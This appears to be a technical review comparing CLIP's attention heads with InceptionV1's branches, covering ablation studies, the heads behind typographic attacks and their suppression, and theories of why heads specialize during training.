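Weakening only head 6 in the last layer raised mean recall from 79.9 percent in the intact model to 81.1 percent. Weakening certain other heads lowered it by up to 3.7 points. Most heads made little difference on their own. In the first six layers, weakening 65 of the 72 heads changed mean recall by 0.3 points or less, but weakening head 11 of layer 3 lowered it by 2.7 points. Such early heads have almost no direct effect in the OpenCLIP models, so the loss probably comes from later layers that use this head's output.

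The gain of 1.2 points is the best of 144 results on the same images, so luck may have exaggerated it. Lin and colleagues also weakened all the individually harmful heads together, which raised mean recall by 2.6 points on the images used to choose the heads and by 1.5 points on separate test images. More than half of the combined gain therefore carried over to new images.

The researchers then used two search methods to look for the best combination of heads. One tried many combinations and kept improving the most successful ones, while the other learned a separate strength for each head. The first method weakened 28 to 40 percent of all heads, depending on the model. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B, this raised mean recall on photographs from the COCO dataset from 58.9 to 61.5 percent. In an ImageNet test with an adapted set of examples, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

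In *Pruning the Paradox*, by contrast, removing ten heads from a ViT-B model lowered its CIFAR-100 score by 16.5 points. The two studies used different models and tasks, and removed heads to different degrees, but the difference in results suggests that which heads are removed matters much more than how many.

A head that lowers performance on one task can still have a useful role. The search used photographs and captions, and its gains were largely limited to photographs. With the first search method, the share of captions for which ViT-B ranked the right image first rose from 74.8 to 77.4 percent across nine kinds of natural image. It fell from 17.1 to 14.6 percent across images of computer code, calculations and Chinese text for translation. The largest drop, from 27.7 to 20.3 percent, was for code. Some of the weakened heads may therefore have carried information that is unhelpful for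 photographs but needed for code. Lin and colleagues didn't match the harmful heads with text labels, so we don't know what that information might be.

### Heads that respond to writing

In a typographic attack, a misleading word in a picture changes how CLIP classifies it. For example, CLIP can classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* looks for the heads responsible without relying on TextSpan's descriptions.

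They built one dictionary of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. If $x_1,\dots,x_H$ are the outputs of the $H$ heads in a layer, the method computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\left([W_1x_1;\dots;W_Hx_H]+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{o}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each matrix $W_i$ takes input only from head $i$, so every feature in $z$ belongs to one head. The method keeps the 128 strongest features and learns to predict the attention block's combined output $\hat{o}$ from them.

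Two scores then identify the heads that respond to writing, and neither needs images with category labels. The Clarity Score is the average pairwise similarity between CLIP's representations of the images that activate a feature most strongly. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images are alike, while a feature for writing scores low because product labels, book covers and street signs have little in common besides text.

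The other score, the normalized Text Attribution Score, uses images to which the researchers added a strip with a word on it. They know which patches contain the word, so they can calculate how much those patches support a feature. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token $j$, and $g_j$ the strength with which that token's value activates the feature. The total activation is $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$. Changing the match score $s_j$ behind the attention weight $a_j$ changes the total by

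$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b).$$

This is positive if the token supports the feature more than the weighted average does. The researchers average the positive values over the patches with text ($T$) and over those without ($O$), and compute

$$\mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{T}{T+O}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature depends mostly on writing. A head's score is the average of these values over all its features.

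The Clarity Score selects only heads that score at least one standard deviation below their layer's average, and the Text Attribution Score selects heads above a similar threshold. Heads that meet neither threshold remain unassigned, whereas ChatGPT labeled every head. The Text Attribution Score's threshold needs some tuning on a small set of images with added text.

In the selected heads, the researchers redirected all of the class token's attention to itself, so that these heads no longer passed on anything from the patches. The table gives average accuracy in recognizing objects for five OpenCLIP models:

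| Heads switched off | Images without an attack | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Chosen by Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain, 46.9 points, was for ViT-H on Disentangling, a set of only 171 photographs of everyday objects with words on sticky notes. The 95 percent confidence interval is 39.4 to 54.4 points, so the gain is large even allowing for the small sample. The loss on ordinary images averaged about 1 point, but the largest model, ViT-bigG, lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. Switching off a selected head only when its output was unusually strong reduced this loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

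The random control is more thorough than in the Waterbirds test. For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads, equal in size to the Clarity Score selection and from the same late layers. On synthetic attacks, switching off a random set changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Switching off the selected heads raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though the margin in ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points. On ordinary images, switching off random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, much more than switching off the selected heads did.

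These heads therefore cause much of CLIP's vulnerability to misleading words. But "reading" may be too strong a word for what they do. When the researchers replaced words with scrambled characters, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads almost identically in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H (0.79). The score thus detects a response to the look of writing, whether or not anyone could read it. In ViT-B, a ranking based on a blank strip along the edge predicted the effect of removing each head about as well as the ranking based on words did, so some of the selected heads in this small model may respond to borders in general. It is also unclear from the study how much of its ordinary ability to read signs or labels CLIP loses without these heads.

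### One dictionary per head or one for all?

Giving each head its own dictionary assumes that features belong to single heads. To test whether separate dictionaries help, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* compares them with a shared one of the same total size. For each method, the researchers ranked the heads and measured how well the ranking matched the gain from removing each head alone (1 would be a perfect match).

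| Ranking method | ViT-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, separate dictionaries | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Text Attribution Score, separate dictionaries | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text Attribution Score, shared dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Direct attribution without a dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |

Separate dictionaries clearly help the Clarity Score but make almost no difference to the Text Attribution Score. A simpler method without a dictionary did better than the Text Attribution Score and nearly as well as the Clarity Score in ViT-H. The shared dictionary also reproduced the attention output more accurately than the separate ones. So separate dictionaries are useful for finding these heads without adding text to the images, but the comparison doesn't prove that single heads are CLIP's natural units.

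The shared dictionary, however, suggests that most features are spread over many heads. When features could draw on any head, the most important head for a feature accounted for only 10 to 14 percent of it, compared with the 6 to 8 percent expected by chance. The most concentrated features Gorton found in InceptionV1 were gathered much more in one branch, although the measures differ. Still, removing a few heads can have a specific effect even when most features are spread out.

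### The evidence for branches

Voss and colleagues don't report ablating branches, and Bozoukov removed activations only to trace connections between features. Tamura did switch off whole branches, but he compared the effects on animate and inanimate categories, which didn't test the branches' labels. A proper test of a color branch would compare the effects of switching it off on tasks that depend on color and tasks that don't, much as location heads are tested on Country-211, a location task.

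The evidence about function is therefore stronger for heads than for branches, mainly because of the location heads and the heads that respond to writing. It doesn't cover every labeled head. For example, none of these studies removed only the shape head of ViT-L and measured how well CLIP could still tell shapes apart.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on the curve branch of mixed3b by replacing the outputs of its 96 neurons with their averages and measuring whether this reduces the network's ability to distinguish shapes more than its ability to distinguish colors. As a control, they could do the same with 96 neurons from the other branches of the block.

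## Do heads and branches divide computation in the same way?

Heads and branches divide computation in much the same way, but they perform different kinds of computation. Each head or branch compresses an input it shares with those parallel to it, and processes it without access to their results. A branch can build new features from simpler ones, while a head mostly gathers information that earlier layers have already extracted.

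### One photograph in both networks

Suppose InceptionV1 and CLIP both process a photograph of a red mug. InceptionV1's mixed3b layer receives the photograph as a 28 by 28 grid, with 256 numbers at each position. The 5x5 branch compresses these to 32 numbers per position, and a neuron with a large filter then detects the curve of the rim. This neuron can't use the 128 numbers per position that the 3x3 branch computes from the same input, or the output of a color neuron in another branch that responds to the red of the mug.

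The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that all four branches pad the edges of the grid so that their outputs have the same height and width. The block can therefore stack the outputs into one grid with 480 numbers per position. A pooling step shrinks this grid to 14 by 14, and then mixed4a receives all 480 numbers. Its neurons are the first that can combine the curve with the color.

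In CLIP, layer 22 receives the photograph as 257 tokens, and the shape head and a color head each compress every token to a query, a key and a value. Both heads receive the whole picture, but neither receives the other's attention weights or values. Each produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for the class token, and the layer adds these vectors to the residual stream. The next MLP block is the first component that can use both vectors.

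Leaving out constant terms, the 5x5 branch and the head compute

$$\text{branch: } \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{25}V_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(R\,x_j)\Big), \qquad \text{head: } \sum_{i=0}^{256}\alpha_i\,W z_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. $R$ compresses the input $x_j$ at each position, and $V_j$ contains the large filters' weights for that position. In the head, $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights, $W$ is the matrix and $z_i$ are the tokens from the decomposition of CLIP.

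Stacking outputs seems very different from adding them, but the next layer adds the stacked outputs anyway. If $b_1,\dots,b_4$ are the outputs of the four branches, a 1x1 filter in mixed4a computes

$$w\cdot[b_1;b_2;b_3;b_4]=w_1\cdot b_1+w_2\cdot b_2+w_3\cdot b_3+w_4\cdot b_4$$

before its own ReLU. The filter has separate weights for each branch, so it can use the curve and ignore the color. In the transformer, later layers receive only the total, and they can separate two heads' contributions only if these point in different directions.

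According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), heads can easily avoid overlapping because each works in a small part of the large residual stream. The 16 heads in one ViT-L layer would fit exactly, since each uses 64 dimensions and the stream has 1,024. But 352 heads have already added to the stream before layer 22, and they would need 22,528 dimensions to avoid overlapping.

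### The case that a head is a branch

Within one layer, a head fits the definition of a branch in *Branch Specialization* because it temporarily has no access to what the other heads compute. It also has a bottleneck, like InceptionV1's 5x5 branch. The head compresses its input to a sixteenth of its size, and the branch to an eighth.

Voss and colleagues don't discuss attention heads, but they extend the idea of a branch to residual networks, which add the output of each block to a running sum as transformers do. Two successive blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn an input $z$ into

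$$z+f_1(z)+f_2\big(z+f_1(z)\big).$$

Two consecutive residual blocks turn an input $z$ into $z+f_1(z)+f_2(z+f_1(z))$. If $f_1$ changes little of what $f_2$ uses, this is close to $z+f_1(z)+f_2(z)$, and the blocks act as parallel branches. Voss and colleagues typically see specialized residual blocks in very deep networks such as ResNet-152, where they suggest a layer's exact depth matters less. They also expect the residual stream to mix unrelated features more than usual, because every block adds to the same sum.

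This could make all 384 heads of ViT-L parallel branches, at least approximately. This is plausible for the last few layers, which all contribute directly to CLIP's output. It can't be right for the whole network, because early heads, such as the influential one in layer 3 of Chinese-CLIP, seem to affect the output mainly through later layers, and so work in sequence with them.

Voss and colleagues observed that in a small branch, a few related features are enough to form a visible pattern. Their three examples from InceptionV1 each make up 9 to 20 percent of a layer. A head in ViT-L makes up 6.25 percent, so by the same reasoning we would expect its role to be at least as clear.

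About half of the labeled heads have a recognizable role. Most heads in layer 20 have none, even though they are the same size as those in layer 22, so something other than size must explain the difference between these layers.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports even less specialization in a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer. The researchers added up the activations within each head, and separately the contributions to the classification. They then measured how unevenly the 12 totals were distributed, using the Hoyer index,

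$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\sum_i|x_i|\big/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $n$ is 12. The index is 0 if all heads have equal totals and 1 if only one head is active. Real heads scored slightly higher than random groups of the same numbers, but the difference was well within the variation between images. The researchers conclude that heads are "minimally specialized".

This is good evidence that the model doesn't use a few heads for one image and different heads for another. It is weaker evidence against roles such as color and shape, because nearly every image has colors and shapes. If 12 heads each handled one such property and contributed equally to every image, the index would be 0 even though the heads were perfectly specialized. A better test of a color role would be to measure how each head's output changes when only an object's color changes.

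### What a branch can build and a head can't

The 5x5 branch applies a ReLU after each of its two convolutions, which allows it to detect combinations of features. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the left and right halves of a circle are present and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is 1 if both halves are present and 0 otherwise. Without the ReLU, both halves together would change the response by exactly the sum of the changes each causes alone.

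Once its attention weights are fixed, a head can only compute weighted sums of the tokens, with the same matrix $W$ applied to each one. The branch has different weights $V_j$ for each position, so it can require one arc on the left and another on the right. If a head gives two patches equal attention, swapping their contents leaves its output unchanged, except for the effect of any position information in the tokens.

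A head's attention weights change with the image, so the head can combine two properties by selecting patches based on one and passing on the other. For example, a head that attends to patches showing a mug and passes on their color outputs the color of the mug. A convolutional branch uses the same filter weights for every image, so it can't select patches this way. It also can't combine information from beyond a fixed neighborhood in one step.

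Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving information between tokens. By that account, CLIP's shape head probably collects shape information that earlier layers, including their MLP blocks, have computed, rather than assembling an oval from arcs as a neuron in the curve branch can. The closest equivalent of the curve branch in a transformer may therefore be a group of heads and MLP neurons in several layers.

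Researchers who study circuits in the 5x5 branch often ignore the ReLU between its two convolutions and treat the two sets of weights as one compressed matrix. To the extent that this works, the inside of the branch is nearly as linear as an attention head. But the branch still ends in a ReLU, which its neurons need to act as detectors.

InceptionV1's branches differ by design. Szegedy and colleagues expected some related signals to be close together and others to be spread over a larger area, so they gave the branches filters of different sizes. They called the particular sizes a matter of convenience. The attention heads in a layer do not differ in design this way.

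### How firm are the boundaries between heads?

Sometimes the division between two heads is arbitrary. If both give every token the same attention weight, their combined output is

$$\sum_i\alpha_iW_1z_i+\sum_i\alpha_iW_2z_i=\sum_i\alpha_i(W_1+W_2)z_i.$$

If two heads weight the patches identically, they act as one head with 128 value numbers instead of 64. The layer's output would be the same whether color was entirely in the first head or split between both. Keeping two properties in separate heads can therefore improve the model's output only if it helps to draw them from different patches.

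*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* provides experimental evidence of this freedom. The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes, so they knew what the models had to compute. The models represented the processes in separate subspaces of the residual stream, but only some heads specialized in one process. Others shared a process with other heads or contributed to several processes. How the heads divided the work depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

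Individual heads could therefore look meaningless even though together they performed the predicted computation. This supports the suggestion by Gandelsman and colleagues that some CLIP heads have a coherent role only in combination. But the experiment used artificial sequences rather than images, so we can't infer from it how many of the CLIP heads with unclear roles work this way.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a study of a language model, suggests the same conclusion. It divides the model's weight matrices into components with specific roles and measures how much of each component belongs to each head. Most of the query and key components have nonzero weights in every head, and none is confined to a single head. The paper calls this weak evidence of computation across heads, since a nonzero weight may contribute very little. The measurement also concerns which tokens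 the heads attend to, whereas CLIP's text labels describe what the heads output.

Features can also span several branches. Gorton found many such features in mixed3b, which shows that different filter sizes don't confine each feature to a single branch.

### A family of detectors or a space of values?

Researchers describe branches by their neurons and heads by directions, and there is a mathematical reason for this. ReLU acts on each number separately, so each neuron in a branch is a distinct unit. A head has no such step. Let $s$ be the 64 numbers that a head computes, $U_h$ its slice of the output matrix and $Q$ any rotation. Then

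$$sU_h=(sQ)(Q^{-1}U_h).$$

Training could have produced the rotated numbers $sQ$ instead of $s$ without changing the head's effect, so only directions in the head's output can have meaning, not individual numbers in $s$ such as the seventeenth.

The curve branch therefore seems to have a family of detectors, each for curves at a certain orientation, while a color head seems to have a subspace in which red, blue and gray are different points. These can be two descriptions of the same information. Suppose a network represents a curve's orientation $\theta$ by the point $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and eight neurons compute

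$$d_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta-\theta_k)-0.5\big),$$

with preferred orientations $\theta_k$ that are 45 degrees apart. Each neuron is active within 60 degrees of its preferred orientation. Any curve activates two or three of them, and their strengths determine its exact orientation. We can describe this as eight curve detectors or as one two-dimensional space of orientations.

The curve manifold that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 has a similar structure. A single block of directions, which could use up to 16 dimensions, was active for curves at every orientation, whereas each neuron or sparse autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. As they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ traced a closed loop. Apart from a constant, such a loop is a sum of waves,

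$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big),$$

where $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors. The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. Each wave takes up a plane, so at most six dimensions contain 89 percent of the variation with orientation. The second wave repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

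The number of detectors in such a family can depend on the method. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes autoencoders trained to reconstruct points on a circle, which spans only two dimensions. The autoencoders could divide the circle among dozens of features, and each additional feature still reduced the training loss a little. So twenty curve features in a dictionary may not correspond to twenty separate things that the network represents.

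CLIP's best example of a space of values is head 8 in layer 23, whose top five TextSpan descriptions are all about color. Gentile and colleagues decomposed the head's weights into pairs of directions, one that it writes to the output and one that it reads from a token. Each of the five strongest pairs links one color to another, such as orange to purple or yellow to blue. The head thus seems to transform color information as a whole. It has no threshold that would make it a detector for orange, although MLP neurons in earlier layers could be such detectors.

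Shape is a harder case than color or orientation, which vary continuously, because arches, triangles, ovals and spheres don't lie on any obvious scale. The shape head may contain several separate subspaces that people group under the word "shape". The curve branch may also contain several, as its circles and spirals may not belong to the orientation loop.

A head also has room for more than one property. In DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without captions, Fel and colleagues found that the average concept took up about three dimensions, even when their method allowed up to 16. If CLIP's concepts are similar in size, a 64-dimensional head could hold about 20 of them without overlap. A subspace could therefore capture color completely and still take up only a small part of a color head.

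It is possible to measure both kinds of unit in the same way. Before multiplying by $U$, an attention layer has 1,024 numbers side by side, 64 from each head, just as mixed3b has 480 numbers from its four branches. Let the rows of $D$ be $b$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace for one property. The share of the subspace in unit $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{b}\lVert D_B\rVert^2,$$

where $D_B$ keeps only the columns that belong to the unit and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all its entries. The shares of all units add up to 1. Rotating a head's 64 numbers doesn't affect its share, and neither does rotating the directions within the subspace. An evenly spread property would have a share of 6.25 percent in each ViT-L head and 20 percent in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b. The shared dictionary that researchers trained on CLIP's attention blocks comes close to this measurement,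 but it treats each direction separately and could split one color space into many features.

### Effects through later layers

The text labels describe what a head adds to CLIP's final sum, but later layers also read what the head has written. In the notation of the decomposition, the direct path from a token $z$ is $PW^{l,h}z$. If a later head $h'$ in layer $l'$ reads the result, it creates a second path,

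$$PW^{l',h'}W^{l,h}z,$$

multiplied by the attention weights of both heads. Elhage and colleagues call such products of output and input weights virtual weights, because they connect two layers as if nothing were between them. Information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, so the second head may be many layers away.

A head can have an important function without any direct effect. The matrix $P$ reduces the class token from 1,024 numbers to 768, which removes at least 256 dimensions of the residual stream. Anything a head writes to those dimensions is missing from the final sum, but later layers can still use it. TextSpan can't describe this part of a head's output because it analyzes only what remains after $P$.

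The neurons in CLIP's MLP blocks add almost nothing directly to the final sum, but they also have second-order effects, which pass through later attention heads and then directly to the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied these effects in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. When they replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer model with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 percent.

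When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy was 52.3 percent. They attribute the smaller drop in accuracy to self-repair, in which later components make up for what is missing. An ablation can therefore also understate what a component normally does. The experiment was on neurons, but the same calculation would work for a labeled head and could show whether a color head also supplies color information to later heads.

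Early branches in InceptionV1 have no direct effect on the output, since everything they compute passes through later blocks. A neuron's label describes which images activate it, so "curve neuron" is still correct even if later blocks use the neuron mainly to recognize dogs. A CLIP head's label instead describes what the head contributes to the output, so a branch and a head can both be labeled "shape" without doing the same thing.

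## Why do heads and branches specialize during training?

The heads in a layer share one design, as do AlexNet's two first-layer branches, so their differences must develop during training. A full explanation must also account for why related features, such as curves and circles, group together in the same head or branch. Several theories describe how heads or branches come to differ, but there is much less evidence on why related features group together.

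### A feedback loop inside a branch

*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al.) suggests that the early and late parts of a branch reinforce each other. The early filters affect the output only through the later filters of the same branch, so training adjusts them to produce features those later filters can use. The later filters in turn learn to detect what they can build from those features. A branch that starts with slightly more color filters could therefore end up with mostly color filters.

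The simplest version of this loop has two weights. Let $a$ measure how strongly the early part of a branch represents short arcs, and $b$ how strongly a later filter uses those arcs to detect circles. Their joint effect is $ab$. If $e$ stands for how much the network would still gain from detecting circles, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt}=e\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=e\,a.$$

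Each weight grows faster when the other is larger. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 in one branch, because a spiral detector there already uses arcs, and 0.1 in another. A new circle detector would at first grow five times as fast in the branch with the spiral detector. The loop could therefore bring together features that share parts.

Voss and colleagues call the loop "our intuition" and their diagram of it hypothetical. They studied trained networks and did not follow a branch through training. They also give an explanation that doesn't require a loop. If the pieces of a network can exchange little information, keeping similar features together is efficient because those features probably need to share more. Both explanations predict the same final arrangement, so researchers can't tell which is right by looking at trained networks. They could instead give one branch a small head start in detecting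 arcs and see whether the circle detectors form there.

### Which branch takes which task?

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a workshop submission from 2021, describes experiments on small networks with two branches. The input was a picture of a striped Gabor pattern, and the network had to report two of its properties, such as angle and average color. After training, the researchers set the output of one branch to zero and measured the error. The table shows the average squared error for angle:

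| Branches | Training | Intact | Without the less important branch | Without the more important branch | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional, one fully connected | Angle and color together | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.3367 | 0.3367 |
| Two identical convolutional | Angle and size together | 0.0079 | 0.0498 | 0.2724 | 0.3381 |
| Two identical convolutional | Switching task every epoch | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.3392 | 0.3392 |
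| Two identical convolutional | Switching task every 10 epochs | 0.0835 | 0.1247 | 0.2453 | 0.3397 |

When one branch was convolutional and the other fully connected, in all ten runs the convolutional branch specialized in angle and the fully connected branch in color. The researchers had expected this, because convolutions suit edge detection while color only requires a simple average. The division stayed the same when they weighted one task much more heavily than the other. A branch's design can therefore determine what it learns, which makes it more plausible that curve features form in InceptionV1's 5x5 branches because of their large filters.

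Identical branches also specialized, though less completely when the network learned angle and size together. When the tasks alternated every ten epochs (passes through the training data), both branches contributed to both tasks. However, these networks had about 13 times the error of networks that switched tasks every epoch, so poor learning may partly explain the sharing.

The researchers expect a feedback loop between branches, in which each branch pushes the other toward a different function. Voss and colleagues instead propose a loop within a branch, and the experiments test neither idea. The tasks are also simpler than InceptionV1's. The network in these experiments had to report angle and color separately, whereas InceptionV1 only had to name the object and developed color and curve features to do so.

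### Identical branches with a summed output

Brokman and Gilboa analyze branches that have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights. The network adds their outputs $v_1,\dots,v_M$ to get its own output $f$. For a weight $w$ in branch $k$, the gradient of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on one example is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=\left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}.$$

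The factor on the right, called collaborative, depends on the whole network's error. Once the network handles an example correctly, this factor is zero and the example no longer changes any branch. If one branch has learned to recognize horses, the others get little training signal from horses. The factor on the left, called distributive, measures how much the branch's own output responds to the weight. If a branch is insensitive to an image, it learns little from that image even when the network gets it wrong.

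This equation alone doesn't make branches specialize, because two branches that each supply half of the right answer also bring the error to zero. The argument therefore depends on which solutions are stable. For squared error, the second derivative that links a weight $w$ in branch $k$ with a weight $w'$ in another branch $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w\,\partial w'}=\left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial v_l}{\partial w'}.$$

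The value linking a weight in one branch to a weight in another is zero for every image to which only one of the two branches is sensitive. If that holds for nearly all images, a change in one branch doesn't alter how training adjusts the other, so each branch can settle independently. Brokman and Gilboa conjecture that training tends toward such states. In an image classifier with 16 branches, they found that these values were close to zero for first-layer weights, as the conjecture predicts.

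Each branch of this classifier, which was trained on CIFAR-10, was a small convolutional network with about 80,000 weights. Some branches became important for particular categories, while others contributed almost nothing. The two most informative branches also divided images within categories. One was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and the other about pictures of whole animals. This looks more like a division by visual property than by object, but the evidence is a selection of the images on which each branch was most confident.

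In a second experiment, nine branches together generated pictures of faces or animals. For faces, different branches produced reflections, diffuse light, color and texture, while for animals they produced parts such as fur patterns, whiskers and eyes. But in the main version, a learned preprocessing step gave each branch a different part of the image information, so the branches did not start out equal. When every branch received the same image, they divided the work similarly, but the quality was lower.

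Brokman and Gilboa's account fits AlexNet's first layer better than InceptionV1, whose branches differ in design. It explains why two branches might learn different features, but not why one branch would learn all the curve detectors.

### How a small lead can grow

The number of layers in a unit affects how quickly a small difference grows. Suppose that several parallel paths can carry a feature, and that each path multiplies its input by $L$ weights of equal size $w$. The path contributes $w^L$, and gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to $w^{L-1}$. For two paths, the growth rates therefore have the ratio

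$$\frac{dw_1/dt}{dw_2/dt}=\left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{L-1}.$$

With one layer, the weights in both paths grow at the same rate. With two layers, they grow in proportion to their size, so a path that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. With four layers, that path's weights grow 33 percent faster than the other's, so its lead increases.

A simple case is a deep linear network, which has layers but no nonlinear step such as ReLU between them. According to Kim and Lee's *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice argued in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* that training such a network with parallel paths concentrates each feature in a single path. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), one of two paths specializes if it finishes learning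 before the other starts, and unequal starting weights make this more likely.

Kim and Lee show that the outcome also depends on the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each training step. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss, is below about $2/\eta$. If one path carries a feature of strength $s$, the sharpness is

$$S=L\,s^{2-2/L}.$$

Dividing the feature equally among $H$ paths of $L$ layers multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$. With 16 paths of four layers, the sharpness falls to a quarter. In simulations with large steps, one path first took over the feature, but training then became unstable and the feature spread to other paths until the solution was flat enough. Kim and Lee observed the same in a small nonlinear network. So a unit can specialize early in training and become less specialized later.

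The linear theory treats each feature separately, so it explains why red might end up in one path but not why blue would join it. For blue to join red, the two features have to share early weights, as the circle and spiral detectors do in the feedback loop example.

### How heads separate in a solvable model

Sagitova and colleagues study a task in which a single attention layer must find one informative token among several that contain only noise. The informative token is at a random position $\epsilon$ and contains a combination of $F$ hidden signals:

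$$X_\epsilon=\sum_{f=1}^{F}\theta_f\,k_f^*+\text{noise}.$$

Here $k_f^*$ is the direction of signal $f$, which is the same in every sequence, and $\theta_f$ is its strength, which varies from one sequence to the next. Each head $h$ has one learned vector $k_h$ and attends most to the tokens that match it. The layer's output is the average over heads,

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(Xk_h)_i\,X_i,$$

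and training makes this output as close as possible to the informative token. The dot product $m_{hf}=k_h^\top k_f^*$ measures how well head $h$ aligns with signal $f$.

If the signals have a nonzero average, all heads first align with that average. In one version of the task, one signal is always positive and the other is positive in half of the sequences and negative in the rest. A head that looks for the positive form of the changing signal is unhelpful when the signal is negative, so it pays to learn this signal only if the heads take opposite sides. They start out nearly identical, and their small random differences have to grow first:

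$$m(\tau)\approx m(0)\,e^{c\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $c$ depends on the data. With 10,000 numbers per token, the initial alignment is around 0.01. It has to grow about a hundredfold, which takes a time of roughly $4.6/c$. In the simulation, the heads began to learn the constant signal at about $\tau=1$ and to separate along the changing one at about $\tau=10$.

When several signals vary, the heads learn them in order of how much they vary, but no head gets a signal to itself. With two such signals and four heads, the heads tend toward the four combinations

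$$k_1^*+k_2^*,\quad k_1^*-k_2^*,\quad -k_1^*+k_2^*,\quad -k_1^*-k_2^*.$$

If the signals were color and shape, every head would depend on both. The model therefore predicts that heads will differ, but it doesn't predict heads with a single role, which make up about a third of CLIP's labeled heads.

Sagitova and colleagues also suggest a reason for redundant heads. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that matches none of the tokens still passes on noise. After training eight heads on four signals, they could remove about four heads with little loss. They also tested Bayes-softmax, which divides the attention scores by a total over all heads, so a poorly matching head can contribute almost nothing. Its heads mostly aligned with single signals. Similarly, when the heads had to find handwritten digits among patches of noise, ordinary softmax heads mixed the digits,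 whereas Bayes-softmax heads separated them.

Unlike CLIP, this model has one layer, no residual stream and no output matrix, and its query does not depend on the input. Its heads all pass on tokens unchanged, so they can differ only in where they attend. Each CLIP head has its own value and output weights, so one head can pass on color while another passes on shape from the same patch. Those weights could also remove some of the noise from poorly matching heads. The theory is therefore a plausible account of how heads begin to differ, but it does not cover differences in what heads pass on, which CLIP's text labels describe.

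### Heads trained to look at different places

Researchers can also use the training objective to make heads differ. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* does this with DINOv2, which trains vision transformers without labels or captions. In DINOv2, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network that receives a different version of the same image.

The researchers added two losses, both based on a randomly placed box. For the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives only the part of the picture inside the box, while the student receives the whole picture. In the student's last attention layer, the method keeps the five heads that attend most to the box and sets the other 11 to zero. For the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the picture with the box masked, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most to the area outside the box.

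To measure the effect, the researchers computed how evenly attention is spread over $n$ positions,

$$E(p)=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attention on position $i$. This normalized entropy is 1 if the attention is completely even and 0 if it is all on one position.

| Training | Average entropy of single heads | Entropy after averaging the heads' attention |
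|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 |
| DINOv2 with both added losses | 0.7492 | 0.9166 |

The images have 196 patches. An entropy of 0.8841 corresponds to even attention over about 106 of them, and 0.7492 to about 52. Individual heads therefore became much more selective, while the heads together still covered almost as much of the picture. The difference between the two columns measures how much the heads' attention patterns differ, and it roughly quadrupled, from 0.042 to 0.167.

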